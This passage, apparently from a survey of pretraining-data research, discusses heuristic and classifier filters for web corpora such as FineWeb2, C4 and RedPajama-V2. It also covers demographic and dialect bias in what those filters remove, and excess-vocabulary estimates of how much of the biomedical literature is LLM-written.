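An upper word-length limit of 10 characters makes sense in English but could remove good text in German, which joins words into long compounds. The lower limit of 3 would remove nearly all Chinese text, because most Chinese words have one or two characters.

One solution is to set the limits by hand. Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) did this for ten European languages in *Falcon2-11B Technical Report*, after looking at how often words of each length occur in each language:

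| Languages | Mean word length allowed |
|---|---|
| English (the Gopher rule) | 3–10 characters |
| French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish | 3–11 |
| Dutch, German, Swedish | 3–13 |
| Czech, Polish | 2–13 |

The lower limit for Czech and Polish probably reflects their many one-letter words, such as "k", "s", "v" and "z" in Czech. For computer code, Malartic and colleagues allowed a mean of up to 100 characters, which still excluded files made up mostly of encryption keys or long web addresses.

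Together with a rule requiring common words, these limits removed only between 0.7 percent of the French data and 3.4 percent of the Spanish, while rules that examine single lines removed between 5 and 12 percent. Malartic and colleagues based the limits on the statistics of each language, so they describe normal text reasonably well, but this doesn't show that they improve a model.

Nobody can set limits by hand for a thousand languages, so Penedo and colleagues looked for a formula that would do it for FineWeb2. They compared several. The one they call MeanStd places the new cut-off as many standard deviations from the mean as the English cut-off is from the English mean:

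c_new = m_new + s_new × (c_Eng − m_Eng) / s_Eng

Here c is the cut-off, m the mean of the attribute over all documents, and s its standard deviation. Suppose the mean word length of English documents averages 5 characters, with a standard deviation of 1. The upper limit of 10 is then five standard deviations above the mean. For a language with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the limit becomes 6.5 + 5 × 1.2 = 12.5 characters.

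MeanStd can fail when a distribution has a different shape from the English one. The English lower limit of 3 characters is two standard deviations below the English mean. For a language with a mean of 1.6 characters and a standard deviation of 0.4, the equivalent limit is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 characters. No word is shorter than one character, so the rule never removes anything.

The Quantile method avoids this by matching the share of documents beyond the cut-off:

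F_new(c_new) = F_Eng(c_Eng)

F(c) is the share of documents with a value of c or less. If F(10) is 98 percent for mean word length in English, a limit of 10 characters removes the top 2 percent of documents. The limit for the other language is the value that 98 percent of its documents fall at or below, perhaps 11.8 characters. The drawback is that this method assumes both languages have the same share of bad documents.

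The comparison also included two simpler methods. MedianRatio multiplies the English cut-off by the ratio of the other language's median to the English median, so a word-length limit of 10 becomes 12 if the median is 6 instead of 5. 10Tail places the cut-off where it removes exactly 10 percent of a reference text, without using the English values.

Each method needs a sample of the language, and Penedo and colleagues tried both Wikipedia and unfiltered web text. The choice can greatly change how much web text is removed. A cut-off that removes the most extreme tenth of Wikipedia articles can remove far more than a tenth of web pages, because web pages are more often unlike encyclopedia articles.

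### The 207 runs behind FineWeb2

Penedo and colleagues tested the methods in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Telugu. For each version of the data in each language, they trained a separate model with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. They divided the rules into three groups and left out any combination of method and group in which a single rule removed over 75 percent of the text in some language, or in which the rules removed nothing. This excluded the unchanged English cut-offs from two groups. The 20 remaining combinations, plus an unfiltered baseline for each group, make 23 versions in nine languages, or 207 models.

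They ranked the versions within each group by score, separately for each language, and averaged the ranks. A rank of 1 is best.

| Group of rules | Best method | Its average rank | Rank without filtering | Versions ranked | Data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb's own rules, such as punctuation at line ends | 10Tail on Wikipedia | 3.00 | 7.00 | 8 | 40% |
| Gopher quality rules, including mean word length | Quantile on Wikipedia | 3.22 | 6.33 | 8 | 47% |
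| Gopher repetition rules | MeanStd on web text | 2.22 | 6.22 | 7 | 26% |

These ranks are good evidence that filtering helps, but weaker evidence about how to choose the cut-offs. If all eight versions were equally good, each would have an average rank of about 4.5 over nine languages, give or take 0.8. The unfiltered text ranks much worse than that in the first group and clearly worse in the second. But the best method in the first group is only 0.56 ahead of the next, a gap that chance could easily produce. The evidence is stronger that MeanStd is the best method for the repetition rules. Unchanged English cut-offs ranked near the middle of that group, averaging 4.22, which suggests that repetition varies less between languages than word length does.

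Ranks also don't show the size of an improvement. For Arabic, Penedo and colleagues published detailed scores from longer training runs of 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised the combined score from 22.1 to 24.2, on a scale where zero is equivalent to guessing. Scores improved on 13 of the 15 benchmarks, though one of these, a test of common sense, accounts for about a third of the gain.

Models trained on the finished corpus outperformed those trained on older multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. Five of the 14 languages were not used to design the pipeline, so the method seems to work beyond the languages it was tuned on. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had built for that language alone produced even better models. A pipeline can also improve the average score while missing a large defect. The Slovak content farm, for example, passed these same filters.

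Penedo and colleagues also recorded how many near-identical copies each document originally had. In French, the filters removed a larger share than usual of documents with no copies and of those with a very large number, and a smaller share of those in between. Models trained on documents from the groups that the filters removed more often also tended to score worse, which is some independent support for the filters. The developers then repeated documents from the best groups up to ten times in the training data, which improved the models further.

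Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Mangosteen*, found that the Thai part of FineWeb2 still contained pages from gambling sites, which are illegal in Thailand. They built a pipeline that used revised versions of the C4 and Gopher rules and classifiers trained on Thai examples to detect gambling and obscene text. To choose the settings, they trained models of 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

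Their pipeline cut the Thai documents from Common Crawl from 202 million to 25 million, and the models' text-generation score on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 3 to 11. It also cut FineWeb2's Thai documents from 35 million to 4.6 million, partly by removing overlap with the other source, and models trained on the smaller version did about as well. Most of what the pipeline removed was therefore unnecessary for a model of this size. These results combine the effects of language identification, deduplication and several kinds of filter, so they can't be credited to the cut-offs on simple measurements alone.

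### Better answers, worse predictions

A filter can improve a model by one measure and harm it by another. The clearest example comes from RedPajama-V2, a collection of 113 billion web documents in five languages. Its developers released it mostly unfiltered, with 46 measurements attached to documents in a large part of it, so that others could apply their own cut-offs. Weber and colleagues trained models of 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens from differently filtered versions. Alongside benchmark scores, they measured perplexity on two varied collections of text, The Pile and Paloma. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For one crawl from 2023, the results were:

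| Version | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on The Pile | Perplexity on Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.4 | 19.7 | 31.1 |
| Gopher rules, near-duplicates removed | 37.6 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
| C4 rules, near-duplicates removed | 36.8 | 36.3 | 56.9 |

Models trained on either filtered version scored better on benchmarks but predicted text less well. The C4 rules nearly doubled perplexity on Paloma. They delete lines without final punctuation and pages with curly brackets, which removes most code, tables and lists, so the model probably saw too little of these formats to predict them well. The filters are worth keeping if the goal is better multiple-choice scores, but perhaps not if the goal is to model everything people write online.

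The unfiltered version also kept its near-duplicates, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of deduplication. A comparison on nine crawls isolates the rules better because both versions had near-duplicates removed. The version filtered with the C4 rules alone scored 35.3, and adding the Gopher rules raised the score to 36.7.

Weber and colleagues conclude that Gopher's natural-language rules, which include word length and common words, work better than its repetition rules, but their results are mixed. On the nine crawls, with the C4 rules and a classifier also applied, the natural-language rules scored 36.7 and the repetition rules 35.9. On the single crawl, where both versions also used a perplexity filter, the repetition rules scored slightly higher, 37.5 against 37.2. With larger models of 1.6 billion parameters, a version using all the Gopher rules scored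 50.0 and one using only the natural-language rules scored 47.9, but their other filters also differed.

### Good text that fails the rules

Heuristic filters remove some good documents because they don't interpret the text. For example, a useful glossary has short lines without full stops, and a chemistry page may have long words and many symbols. Developers who have the resources now often add a classifier that estimates quality from the text itself.

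FineWeb's developers built a classifier by using the language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then training a much smaller model to predict the ratings. They kept only pages that scored at least 3 to produce FineWeb-Edu. In training runs of 350 billion tokens, this raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent, and on the science questions of ARC from 46 to 57 percent. The three filters chosen from histograms had raised the average benchmark score by about one point. The classifier has an advantage on these benchmarks because it selects text that resembles school material, but the difference between the gains is still large.

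In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) used the classifier to check what heuristic filters remove. They applied the Gopher and C4 rules and a perplexity filter to 13 crawls. The filters reduced the text that the classifier rated as high quality from 127 billion tokens to 104 billion, a loss of 18 percent. Their totals imply a loss of 24 percent for all other text. If the classifier is right, the filters were only slightly more likely to remove ordinary or bad text than good text. The filters may still catch defects that the classifier misses, such as broken formatting, which it was not trained to recognise.

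Next, Su and colleagues exempted the highly rated text from the filters. They trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, far more than in most ablation runs. Web text made up 73 percent of the training data, and the rest was the same for every model.

| Filters applied to | MMLU | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No web text | 55.5 | 60.3 |
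| Only text without a high rating | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting highly rated text from filtering raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points compared with filtering everything, but lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 0.3. MMLU consists of exam questions, where educational text should help most. The exemption also raised the share of highly rated text, measured in tokens, from 7.5 percent to about 9 percent. That increase can't fully explain the gain, because the unfiltered version has the lowest share, 7 percent, and still did better on MMLU than the fully filtered one.

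Switching to a different program for extracting text from web pages, with the filters still on, raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 55.4, an effect similar in size to that of removing the filters. Su and colleagues exempted high-quality text from the filters mainly to keep more of it, and this did no obvious damage to the benchmark results.

### Noise, short runs and the choice of benchmarks

Training two models on almost the same data gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Penedo and colleagues did this, in effect, when they tested cut-offs for the confidence of language identification. One Arabic model scored 15.4 after a cut-off removed 5.0 percent of the data, and another scored 16.1 after a slightly higher cut-off removed 5.4 percent. For Turkish, removing 5.0, 6.1 and 6.6 percent gave scores of 10.3, 9.3 and 10.2. Removing another half a percent of the data is unlikely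 to change a score by a whole point, yet many of the filters in this section have effects no larger than that.

Careful selection of benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 benchmarks and kept 84. To measure noise, they trained four models on unfiltered text with different random settings, and for most benchmarks they required the average score to be at least 20 times the standard deviation between the models. A benchmark with an average of 40 percent could pass this test with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the noise, but testing many filters and keeping the best one reintroduces some of it, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to chance.

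Short runs also don't show the disadvantage of removing text. Every model in a comparison trains on the same number of tokens, so a strict filter isn't penalized as long as enough text remains. One of FineWeb's candidate filters removed 57 percent of all tokens and scored the same as one that removed under 4 percent. The difference would matter in full-scale training. If a developer has 10 trillion tokens and a filter removes 60 percent of them, a run of 16 trillion tokens goes through the remaining text four times, compared with 1.6 times without the filter. Su and colleagues filter less partly because earlier research found that the benefit of repeating text declined after about four passes.

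Rules about duplicates are especially hard to test on a small sample. FineWeb's developers illustrated this by simulating 100 identical crawls of 200 billion tokens each, so that every document had 100 copies. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document still appeared only once. Repetition would therefore have almost no effect on a model trained on that sample, even though training on the whole corpus would repeat every document 100 times.

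The same kind of experiment could test whether a corpus whose token frequencies are closer to Zipf's law produces a better model. A filter that improves the fit also changes which documents remain, so a higher score would not by itself show that the better fit was the cause. The filter should be compared with another that removes the same amount and kinds of text without changing the fit. Switching to a different tokenizer changes the frequencies without changing the documents, but it also changes how much text fits into a fixed number of tokens, which could itself affect the score.

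Mean word length, the oldest of these measurements, is popular but has had little direct testing. FineWeb's developers adopted the Gopher limits as part of a larger set of rules. Penedo and colleagues adjusted the limits for each language but tested them together with the other quality rules, and the comparisons in RedPajama-V2 and Nemotron-CC also switched whole groups of rules on or off. Measuring what the limits contribute would require removing that one rule and leaving the rest in place. The limits affect few documents that the other rules would keep, so the difference might well be too small to detect in a run of 28 billion tokens.

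## Which people and dialects the counts show and the filters remove

A filter can raise a model's benchmark scores and still remove one group's writing far more often than another's. Auditors use three measurements to look for this bias and for stereotypes in the remaining text. They count pronouns and identity terms, such as "woman" or "Muslim", assuming that frequent mentions mean good representation. They measure which words occur near those terms, assuming that words in the same document are connected in meaning. They also compare how much of each group's text a filter removes, which requires knowing who wrote a text or whom it is about. Web pages seldom state this, so auditors usually have to infer it.

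### Counting pronouns and identity terms

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on a language model from Meta, includes an early count of this kind. Its figures are easy to misread because each one is a share of a subset. It gives 28 percent for "she" and its other forms, for example, but only among the 75 percent of English documents that contain some form of "he", "she" or "they". Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all documents:

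| Term | Share of documents in its category | Category's share of all documents | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he" and its forms | 50.7% | 75.2% | 38.2% |
| "she" and its forms | 28.5% | 75.2% | 21.4% |
| "female" | 50.0% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| "male" | 39.1% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| "American" | 69.4% | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| "Christian" | 33.2% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| "Jewish" | 13.0% | 7.9% | 1.0% |

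In Llama 2's pretraining data, "he" occurs in almost 1.8 times as many documents as "she", yet "female" occurs in more documents than "male". The model's developers suggest that this may reflect markedness, the habit of naming a trait mainly when it seems unusual. For example, someone may write "a female pilot" but call a man just "a pilot". A high count for "female" could therefore mean that writers treat men as the norm.

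The choice of terms also affects the result. Llama 2's developers excluded "straight", "white" and "black" from their lists of top terms because they have many other uses. That was reasonable, but it left "European" as the most common term for race or ethnicity. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares whole groups of terms in two much smaller corpora. In both, terms for white people were the most overrepresented, followed by terms for Black people, with terms for Asian people far behind.

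A list of terms also misses people whom a text mentions only by name, so the audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) looks up names in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and country of birth. This works for people with Wikidata entries, such as Marie Curie, but not for most people who appear on the web.

### Words that occur together

To find out what a corpus links with a term, auditors compare how often two words share a document with how often they would by chance. Let p(x) and p(y) be the shares of documents that contain each word, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

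PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) divides this by the highest value it could have for a pair that common:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−log₂ p(x, y))

NPMI is 1 for words that occur only together, 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and −1 for words that never occur together. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 with "Jewish", 2,000 with "singles" and 1,000 with both. By chance, 20 would have both, so the pair is 50 times as common as expected. The PMI is log₂ 50, or about 5.64. The share of documents with both words is 0.001, and dividing the PMI by −log₂ 0.001, or about 9.97, gives an NPMI of 0.57.

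Normalising makes the most difference for rare words. Two words that occur only together have a PMI of 10 if they share 1,000 of the million documents, but 20 if they share just one. Their NPMI is 1 in both cases, so the rare pair no longer outranks the common one. But a pair that occurs only once can still get the maximum score, so auditors need a minimum count here, as they do with effect sizes.

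FineWeb's developers used a different score, TF-IDF, for the bias analysis in *The FineWeb Datasets*. It multiplies a word's frequency within a document by a factor that is larger for words found in few documents. A page that repeats a word many times therefore counts for more than it would in the NPMI example. The developers took a sample of 10 billion tokens and counted eleven terms for gender, age and religion. "Man" was much more common than "woman", and "Christian" was much more common than any other religious term. They then scored the words that share documents with each term:

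| Word | Jewish | Christian | Muslim | Hindu | Buddhist | Atheist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dating | 0.212 | 0.192 | 0.164 | 0.146 | 0.133 | 0.009 |
| singles | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.002 |
| god | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.080 |

In documents that contain "Christian", "dating" scores seven times as high as "god". The developers give "christian dating" and "jewish singles" as example phrases, both typical of advertisements for dating sites. Part of the count for "Jewish" therefore comes from dating sites advertising to Jewish people rather than from writing about Judaism. "Atheist" is the only one of the six terms whose accompanying words suggest that people are mostly discussing religion.

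In the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, the associations are less about dating. "Man" is associated with "king" and "war", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother". One would expect this from pages about history and health, but the associations are still stereotyped.

Text can mention a group often and still be hostile to it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". About 73 percent of these words were positive near "Jewish", compared with 66 percent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A negative word in the same paragraph may describe a war or a crime against Arabs, so the gap doesn't directly measure what writers think of them. Dodge and colleagues also asked a model trained on C4 questions such as which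 of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Its answers were also more negative about Arabs, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the text was the cause.

### C4's word blocklist

C4's developers removed every document that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. This cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

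Dodge and colleagues computed the PMI between mentioning an identity and being removed to find out which groups the blocklist affected. A higher PMI means a higher removal rate, because PMI here is the logarithm of the ratio between the removal rate for documents that mention the identity and the rate for all documents. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest PMI, above terms for race and ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents, they judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed legislative debates about same-sex marriage.

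They also compared dialects, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. The blocklist removed 42 percent of documents labelled African American English, 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English and 6 percent of those labelled White-aligned English. Some of this gap may come from the method. If a swear word is more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, it can cause a document both to be labelled African American English and to be removed.

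### Simple rules and trained classifiers

Many quality classifiers score how closely a text resembles a set of good examples, unlike heuristic filters. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of quality classifiers and heuristic filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries from these pages, then applied ten filters to another page from each site. They didn't look at race or gender, which people state less often.

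The Gopher rules, with their usual cut-offs, removed these shares of pages:

| Grouped by | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Fashion, 47% |
| Occupation | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Type of owner | Individuals, 26% | Organisations, 28% |

Topic made far more difference than region. Many pages about fashion or online shopping are lists of products, and Lucy and colleagues suggest that much of the original content was visual. The rules also removed 38 percent of pages by illustrators, probably for the same reason. Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than other pages, even within the same topic, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

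One study compared classifiers by simulating the removal of the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A replica of the quality classifier used for GPT-3, whose good examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. When only the highest-scoring tenth was kept, 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers' pages remained. The classifier's good examples presumably included plenty of news and very little about home inspection, so these results don't show that home inspectors write badly.

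The largest regional differences came from language identification. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages from Eastern Asia as from Northern Europe. Some of these pages included a translation, while others were entirely in English but contained many Asian names, which the program misclassified as another language. Pages from Asia still had the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic.

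In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-3 classifier within a single genre. They scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and linked each school to census data about its area. Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas had higher average scores, but each factor had a modest effect. A doubling of home values, or 17 percentage points more adults with degrees, went with a score one point higher on a scale of 0 to 100.

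According to their estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 60 percent of local adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than a school in a fully rural county where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Topic again had a larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points.

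The scores also did not match other standards of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as high as those from reliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the score much better than the examiner's grade did.

These results may not apply to newer classifiers, which learn from different examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the DCLM classifier, whose examples of good text are machine-written responses to instructions and popular Reddit explanations instead of books and Wikipedia. A classifier like this may well score informal writing higher, but checking that would require repeating the newspaper test.

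### African American English in newer corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used to 12 corpora, several of them recent. It labelled as African American English 0.07 percent of the documents in C4, 0.03 percent in FineWeb, 0.01 percent in DCLM-baseline and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu. Their figure of 0.007 percent for RedPajama is doubtful because it represents 63,189 documents, but RedPajama includes a copy of C4, where they found 280,604.

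Three native speakers of the dialect then read 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts to which the classifier had given a 50 to 60 percent probability of being African American English, but in only 23 percent of those with a probability above 90 percent, where the classifier was least reliable. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The annotators thought 51 percent of the C4 texts that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

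Doubts about the dialect labels also affect the evidence on filters. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on text from RedPajama-V2, and 13 gave lower average scores to text labelled African American English than to text labelled White Mainstream English. But the comparison used only texts whose labels had a probability of at least 80 percent, and annotators had rejected most of the C4 labels in that range. The texts labelled African American English were also about a third shorter, and quality classifiers tend to give shorter texts lower scores. Some of the difference may be due to length and keyword lists. In a second test, on transcribed conversations, song lyrics and tweets, most filters scored the conversations highest. But all of this text was African American English, so the test can't show whether the filters would score similar conversations between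 white speakers higher.

Filters meant to remove harmful text can have a similar problem. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that all the rule-based and classifier-based strategies it tested removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Meta did no additional filtering of Llama 2's training data, partly to avoid what its developers call "accidental demographic erasure". This leaves hateful text in the corpus, so the developers have to deal with its effects later.

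### Whether a low count matters to the model

Llama 2's developers suggested that a model trained on text with fewer uses of "she" might learn less about the contexts in which the word occurs. Testing this requires counts from the model's own training corpus. *ROBBIE* (2023) gives counts of identity terms in several public corpora, but cautions that these counts can't be compared directly with the bias of models trained on other text.

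The link between frequency and performance is well established for facts. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) cites Razeghi and colleagues (2022) and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) among the studies that related a finished model's behaviour to how often terms occur together in its training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that in many languages, too, models are more likely to recall frequent facts, and that this pattern appears early in training.

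How often two words occur together seems to matter more than how often one of them occurs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines how simply a model encodes relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. This simplicity correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occurred together, but only at 0.66 with the frequency of the first name alone. The study measured the model's internal representations, not its accuracy. A count of "Jewish" may likewise be less informative than a count of the words around it.

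These are all correlations, and frequent facts may be easier to learn for other reasons, such as clearer explanations. Ruling this out requires changing the data. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model from scratch after removing 30 percent of its training corpus, but a cut that large also changes the mix of subjects. Nadkarni and colleagues made smaller changes, using two OLMo 2 models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They returned to an early point in training, edited the next batch of documents and trained again on the edited batch.

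In one experiment, replacing documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", lowered accuracy on the chosen facts and barely changed accuracy on others. These documents made up at most 4.7 percent of the batch. Accuracy on the chosen facts was still at least 31 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. The models stopped learning the facts completely only when every document that mentioned either name was replaced, which was up to 44 percent of the batch. Adding documents that contained both names made the models learn facts earlier.

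In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues tested two models for gender bias by checking which of two people in a sentence, such as a developer and a designer, the models thought a pronoun referred to. They chose sentences that the models got right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the occupation. Then, in training documents that mentioned those occupations, they changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. This reduced the bias in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female occupations. This is good evidence that the pronouns around an occupation affect a model's behaviour, at least early in training, but it doesn't show that more uses of "she" elsewhere in the corpus would have the same effect.

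The evidence on dialects is weaker. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on FineWeb predicted African American English tweets better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, which has about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share of documents labelled as that dialect. But the FineWeb model also did better on Reddit and 4chan posts, so the cause could be a shortage of informal writing in general rather than of the dialect specifically. A training experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing some of the informal text in a corpus with informal text in African American English. Native speakers would need to choose the new text, because the classifier used to label the documents would probably select text that isn't in the dialect, such as lists of rappers.

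## Word frequencies over time and the spread of machine-written text

If the documents in a corpus carry dates, an auditor can estimate how much of it is machine-written by comparing recent word frequencies with earlier ones, without classifying individual documents. The method comes from epidemiology, where statisticians measured the toll of the Covid pandemic by projecting earlier death rates forward and counting the deaths above the projection. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) projected past word frequencies to 2024 and treated a sudden excess as a sign that authors were using language models such as ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

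They worked with 15.1 million English abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2010. A word's frequency here is the share of abstracts that contain it at least once, so repeating a word within an abstract makes no difference. Their preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), gives the projection as

expected frequency in 2024 = f₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(f₂₀₂₂ − f₂₀₂₁, 0)

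Under a linear projection, a word that rose from 4 percent of abstracts in 2021 to 5 percent in 2022 should reach 7 percent in 2024. If a word was falling, the projection holds it level, which makes any measured excess smaller. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as projected, and the more ordinary word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its projection.

Words also jump in frequency for reasons unrelated to language models, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis for every year from 2013. They found up to 190 excess words a year during the pandemic and 454 in 2024. They classified each word as content or style without seeing which year it came from. Nearly all the pandemic words were content words, such as "remdesivir", but 379 of the 2024 words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic could explain a rise in "remdesivir" but would hardly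 explain one in "showcasing".

Some jumps in word frequency came from text that publishers added to abstracts. A journal may start adding a copyright line or the words "Communicated by" one year, and those words then show an excess. For the preprint, Kobak and colleagues removed such strings from about 270,000 abstracts. Web pages contain far more text of this kind, so the method is harder to apply to a crawl than to a collection of abstracts.

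### From an excess to a share of documents

Suppose that a share b of the documents is machine-written. Let p_human be the share of human-written documents that contain a certain word, and p_LLM the share of machine-written ones that do (LLM stands for large language model). The share of all documents that contain the word is then a mixture of the two:

q = (1 − b) p_human + b p_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides and dividing gives

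b = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

An auditor can count q and can estimate p_human by projecting the old trend. The difficulty is p_LLM, which depends on the models and prompts that authors used. But it can't be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible, so the result can only be too low:

b ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human) ≥ q − p_human

The last expression is the difference between the observed and expected frequencies. It is the weaker bound because dividing a positive number by another that is at most 1 never makes it smaller.

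Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, illustrate both bounds with the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50 percent of the abstracts they examined, against an expected 33 percent. The 17-point gap implies that at least 17 percent of the abstracts were machine-written. The tighter lower bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent, which would be the true share only if every machine-written abstract contained "these". If 60 percent of them did, the true share would be 0.17/0.27, or 63 percent.

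A single word therefore gives a weak bound, but a group of words can give a stronger one if q is the share of documents that contain at least one of them. Kobak and colleagues tried two groups with no words in common. One contained 291 rarer style words and had a gap of 13.6 points. The other contained ten common style words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", and had a gap of 13.4 points. They concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts. The preprint, which had data only up to June 2024, put the minimum at about 10 percent.

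### The estimate of 89 percent

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the tighter bound to 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of open-access biomedical papers. They kept the 379 style words as markers and projected the 2018 to 2022 trend forward. To choose a group, they took all markers rarer than a threshold and tried 19 thresholds. For abstracts in December 2025, the bound is 11 percent with the 200 rarest markers but 68 percent with the best group.

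Adding words helps because nearly every machine-written document will contain at least one word from a large group, so p_LLM approaches 1 and the bound approaches the true share. With too many words, though, nearly every human-written document also contains one, so the bound's denominator shrinks towards zero and small errors produce large errors in the bound. Holzwarth and colleagues discarded any threshold with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate.

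| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods sections | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion sections | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passages from full papers | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89 percent is the share of papers in which a language model wrote or revised at least part of the text. The last row is more informative for someone training on these papers because it is closer to the share of text that a model wrote or revised. It may be somewhat too low, since a short machine-written passage is less likely to contain a marker word.

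Earlier estimates were much lower, mostly because they used the plain gap instead of the tighter bound. The tighter bound can also be written as 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p_human), which compares the number of documents that contain none of the marker words with the number expected. In Holzwarth and colleagues' figures for a fixed group of 251 words, the share of full papers with at least one of the words rose from 83 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2025, so the share with none fell from 17 percent to 5 percent. If people still wrote as they did in 2022, human-written papers would be at most 5/17 of the total, or 29 percent, and at least 71 percent would be machine-written. The published figure is 68 percent because the words were already becoming more common. The plain gap for the same papers is only about 12 points, and other studies that used plain gaps put the share for 2024 at 12 to 16 percent.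 Part of the difference could still come from the choice of papers, as Kobak and colleagues included many that are not open access.

Other studies measured p_LLM by prompting models to write or revise abstracts. Two of them gave estimates of 35 and 18 percent for computer science preprints from early 2024, which suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the prompts. Survey results are closer to the new figures. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70 percent of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

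### Would people have kept writing the same way?

Holzwarth and colleagues checked their procedure on simulated data with a known share of machine-written documents. The simulation had 100,000 documents per period and 500 marker words, each 1.5 to 6 times as common in machine-written documents as in human ones. The procedure recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points at every level from 0 to 100 percent. This is good evidence that picking the highest bound doesn't distort the result much. But human word use stayed constant in the simulation, so it didn't test the projection, which is the riskiest step.

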